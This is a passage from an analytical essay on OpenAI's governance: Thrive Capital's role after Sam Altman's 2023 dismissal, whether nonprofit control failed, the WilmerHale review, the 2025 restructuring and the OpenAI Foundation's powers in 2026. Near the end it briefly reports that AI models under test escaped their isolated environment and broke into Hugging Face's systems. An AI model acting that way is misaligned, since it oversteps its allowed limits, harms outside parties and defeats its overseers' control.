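Kushner had known Altman for more than a decade and stood to lose several hundred million dollars. In November 2023 he had both personal and financial reasons to help Altman, so one can't tell from his conduct which mattered more. He might not separate them himself. Royle (2024), in *Joshua Kushner*, listed Kushner's belief in the person running OpenAI first among his reasons for investing. Having invested partly because of Altman, Kushner had a financial reason to be loyal to him.

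Thrive also benefits from a reputation for loyalty. The Financial Times reports that the firm wins deals partly by staying with founders through crises. In August 2024, after Thrive raised $5 billion for new funds, Altman wrote publicly that there was no investor he would "recommend more highly than josh", The Information reports. Thrive raised another $10 billion in February 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

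The firm's largest reward came from OpenAI itself. In October 2024 Thrive led a funding round of almost $7 billion, investing more than $1 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Over half of Thrive's investment came from its own funds and the rest from partners. This time it received preferred shares, which would be paid out first in a sale or liquidation. OpenAI also gave Thrive an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation. The Financial Times says the option lasted until the end of 2025, while Stern says it lasted until January 2026 and that no other investor got one.

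By October 2025, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $1 billion invested at the option price would then have been worth about $3.3 billion ($1 billion × 500/150).

Stern attributes these terms to Thrive's conduct "in wartime", and gratitude may have played a part. But the deal came nearly a year after the crisis, not "a few months" after it as he says, and OpenAI had ordinary reasons to treat Thrive well. It needed a lead investor who would commit a very large sum at a price many found excessive, and both Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz stayed out of the round.

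## What the episode says about investors and nonprofit control

OpenAI's investors had no legal say over who ran it in November 2023, yet Sam Altman, the chief executive many of them wanted, was back in charge within five days of his dismissal. Critics concluded that nonprofit control had failed the first time a board used it against investors' wishes. Judging that claim requires distinguishing formal control, the legal right to make a decision, from practical power, the ability to make a decision last or get it reversed, with or without that right. OpenAI's directors had the formal control to dismiss Altman but lacked the practical power to prevent his return.

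During the crisis, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked about a hypothetical, quoted in Willison (2023), in which OpenAI's investors protest but have "no legal recourse" because they agreed to the structure. The nonprofit board pays them their capped return and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. Legal rights settle the matter in Levine's story, but the real directors reversed their decision before anyone went to court.

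It also matters whether outsiders influenced the board or captured it. Investors influence a board whenever it changes a decision because of them. They capture it when it comes to serve them, though it was meant to be independent of them, and so favours them in one decision after another without having to be threatened. A board that gives way once, when nearly all its staff threaten to leave, has not necessarily changed whom it serves. The five days alone therefore can't show capture. Evidence for it would have to come from what OpenAI's boards did afterwards.

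### The critics' argument

Put in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman.
2. OpenAI depended on money, computing power and staff that the board did not command.
3. The people who supplied them demanded that the board reverse its decision.
4. The board gave way because of that demand.
5. So nonprofit control failed when the board used it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the directors had the legal right to remove Altman. They seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him, and *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), argues that if so, they were fulfilling their duties to the charity in removing him.

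Other scholars object that the directors did not have to answer to anyone for how they used this right. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas found it alarming that a company, and indirectly everyone else, was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only vaguely. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that unelected directors at AI companies can override investors, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). Anyone who shares these concerns could see the revolt of November 2023 as a useful check on the board.

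### Was the structure at fault, or the directors?

OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut them off, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review. The directors also depended on Altman for information. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

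Every board depends on people it can't command, yet most boards can still dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's directors gave the staff no convincing reason for Altman's dismissal and had not prepared Microsoft for it. In a commentary, the Swiss business school IMD saw "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair. The board might have kept enough of the staff to survive if it had explained itself and lined up support beforehand.

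Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors. He wrote in The Information that the affair showed how the wrong board can damage a company, and that impressive titles can hide a poor understanding of how entrepreneurs innovate. In his view, the best companies follow their founders, and the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. He also accused the directors of misapplying effective altruism in a way that could have delayed free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone.

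Khosla's complaint about the directors' competence could be valid even though he had money at stake. But he was partly objecting to the structure, because OpenAI gave the nonprofit board control so that it could overrule a founder.

The structure also made the directors' mistakes more likely. They acted fast and in secret because Sutskever expected Altman to thwart them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that a board with no shareholders, far removed from employees' daily work, may have misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. It is hard to say from one case how much a more skilful board would have achieved.

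### Investors, Microsoft or employees

Gadinis (2026) makes the critics' argument most bluntly, writing in slides for a class on corporate AI law that in the capped-profit company the nonprofit board keeps formal control "until investors overwhelm it". This doesn't fit the order of events well, since the directors gave way only after the employees' letter.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* has a better explanation, which starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argue that boards of publicly traded companies tend to abandon social goals over time, partly because they fear that a bidder who cares only about profit will buy the company and replace them. OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders of this kind, but it had given claims on its future profits to its employees and Microsoft, and it could not function without either.

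The article calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell. An engineer with shares has the same financial interest and can also stop work, and a supplier of computing power can cut it off. On this account, OpenAI kept profit-seeking shareholders away from the board and then gave the same motive to people and firms with far more power over it.

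This is also the only one of these scholarly accounts that discusses Thrive and the share sale. It reports that OpenAI completed the sale in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion. It also reports that, during the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing their own at zero. It treats Thrive as a buyer of shares and does not accuse the firm of pressing the board. The article says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. It also gives the increase from $29 billion to $80 billion as "nearly 300%", when it is about 176%.

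Aprill and colleagues make a similar point about motives, though they don't mention Thrive or the tender. They write that the employees' letter might have meant more if the employees had not had an interest in "cashing in" on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and that outside investors had similar incentives.

Legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) concentrates on Microsoft and draws lessons from the crisis for companies whose products could do great social harm. Matteo Gatti explains one of these lessons in his Jotwell review of the article. Microsoft could not vote on OpenAI's future, but by hiring Altman and his colleagues it could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying the other shareholders. Even if a company writes strict limits into its own rules, its employees can take what they know to a company without such limits.

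Thrive would have been one of the shareholders Microsoft didn't pay, so the investors did not all have the same power. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computers, while Thrive could only offer to buy their shares. Levine (2024) makes a similar distinction about ownership in a later column, *Who Owns OpenAI?*, which asks whether Microsoft owns the company, having invested nearly $14 billion.

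Toner and McCauley, two former directors, wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This was their main conclusion, and it did not blame any one person or group. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. Profit incentives affected employees as well as investors, so their claim still holds even if Kushner and the other venture capitalists made no difference.

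*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, and that shares earned over three years won't discipline someone whose work might cause harm in twenty. Tallarita, like Toner and McCauley, looks to governments. He warned that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023).

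### Did yielding serve the mission?

The directors may have given way because they came to accept the executives' argument that OpenAI's collapse would harm its mission. The researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. The AI critic Gary Marcus argues along these lines in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He thinks the directors showed good faith by stepping down and restoring Altman when the company might otherwise have dissolved.

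If this is right, it changes how we should judge the directors, but it does less to rescue the structure. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave the shop alone may be making the best decision for the shop, but the gang still has power over it. In the same way, the directors could have followed their duty faithfully at every step and still have lost practical power, because other people had made every alternative worse. (The employees, unlike the gang, had every right to leave.)

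The directors won some concessions in the settlement, which kept Altman off the board for a time and provided for an outside review. Fortune (2023) nevertheless described the new board as more favourable to Altman. Investors got no voting seat, which is some evidence that they did not take control of the board that week.

The board could not dismiss Altman and keep its staff, at least after handling the dismissal as it did. That is a serious weakness in nonprofit control, but it doesn't support the critics' usual conclusion that investors could get whatever they wanted from the board.

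### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale's outside review might have clarified why the directors changed their minds, but OpenAI published only a summary of it, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale began work in December 2023, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The review found that the board's announcement of 17 November gave its reasons accurately, and that the decision was not prompted by concerns about safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the decision to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders,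 making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OODA Loop (2024) reports that Taylor told reporters the review also concluded that the directors had acted in good faith.

If these findings are right that the directors did not act out of concern about safety, Khosla was wrong to blame their fear of existential risk, and their admirers were wrong to see a simple fight between safety and profit. But the findings don't contradict Toner's complaint that Altman had been dishonest with the board. In a joint statement responding to the review, she and McCauley said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

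When the two women criticised OpenAI in The Economist that May, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they relied on the review's finding that worries about the pace of AI development had not prompted the dismissal. They also wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in their dealings with him, but that is weak evidence about what he told their predecessors.

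The review found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but the summary does not say whether his conduct justified it. The summary also does not explain why the directors took him back, or mention Microsoft, Thrive or the tender offer. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to want the settlement to look sound. By their account, however, the old board itself had asked them to serve.

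### Investors and the plan to end nonprofit control

Investors' leverage is easier to see in OpenAI's later fundraising. The October 2024 round valued the company at $157 billion, including the new money. The preferred shares and option Thrive received gave it a better claim on OpenAI's profits, but there is no sign that they gave it a vote over the nonprofit.

Some investors wanted OpenAI's nonprofit structure to change. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, they had become increasingly nervous that it could prevent them from earning a return. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control over its technology in exchange for tens of billions of dollars to spend on charity. Understanding AI describes the plan as an answer to investors' fears. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give it, so investors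 could press for change by declining to invest, without lobbying a director or threatening a lawsuit.

OpenAI's need for capital could have led to this plan even if the board had never dismissed Altman, so the plan should not be treated as a result of the crisis. But it does show that investors can shape a nonprofit's decisions without an emergency.

In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain replied that the revised plan was too weak, because the new company's directors would not have to put the charitable mission above everything else.

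The two attorneys general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" before OpenAI made concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. State officials therefore helped protect the mission, a job OpenAI's founders had meant for the nonprofit board.

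### The nonprofit's powers in late 2026

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still has formal control, but of a different kind.

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit board could do it directly | The company's board decides, and the nonprofit appoints and can remove that board |
| Duty of those running the business | Mission ahead of profit | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance that includes shareholders' financial interests |
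| Investors' returns | Capped | Not capped |
| Directors | One board in charge | Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |

Most of what outsiders know about the nonprofit's powers over the company comes from *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which compared OpenAI's conduct with its promises to the attorneys general. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it choose the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for any change to the mission and any sale of material assets. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model.

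If the company's directors wanted to dismiss Altman today for the reasons their predecessors gave, they might have to weigh the financial harm to shareholders. The rule that they consider only the mission applies to safety and security decisions, and WilmerHale concluded that those reasons had nothing to do with either. The nonprofit's board could replace the company's directors, and its members would owe their duty to the mission when doing so, but most of them sit on both boards and would be overruling themselves. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision.

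There is some evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is hard to reconcile with complete capture, although he was describing his own committee and the circumstances of the delays are not public.

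A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led up to the break-in. In its September 2026 report, the campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

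The campaign also complained that Kolter was the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September OpenAI added a second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment, this met the attorneys general's minimum requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

The nonprofit's finances now depend more visibly on the company's success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave away about $41 million that year. Critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy worry about this dependence on a single company. Taylor sees it as an advantage, because commercial success will pay for charitable work. But the dependence also means a board decision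 that frightens investors can cost the charity billions of dollars, even if none of its directors owns a share.

OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. It confidentially filed paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, while remaining "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive a listing. After a listing, employees could sell their shares without needing a buyer like Thrive, but they could also see the share price fall the same day if the board dismissed a popular chief executive.
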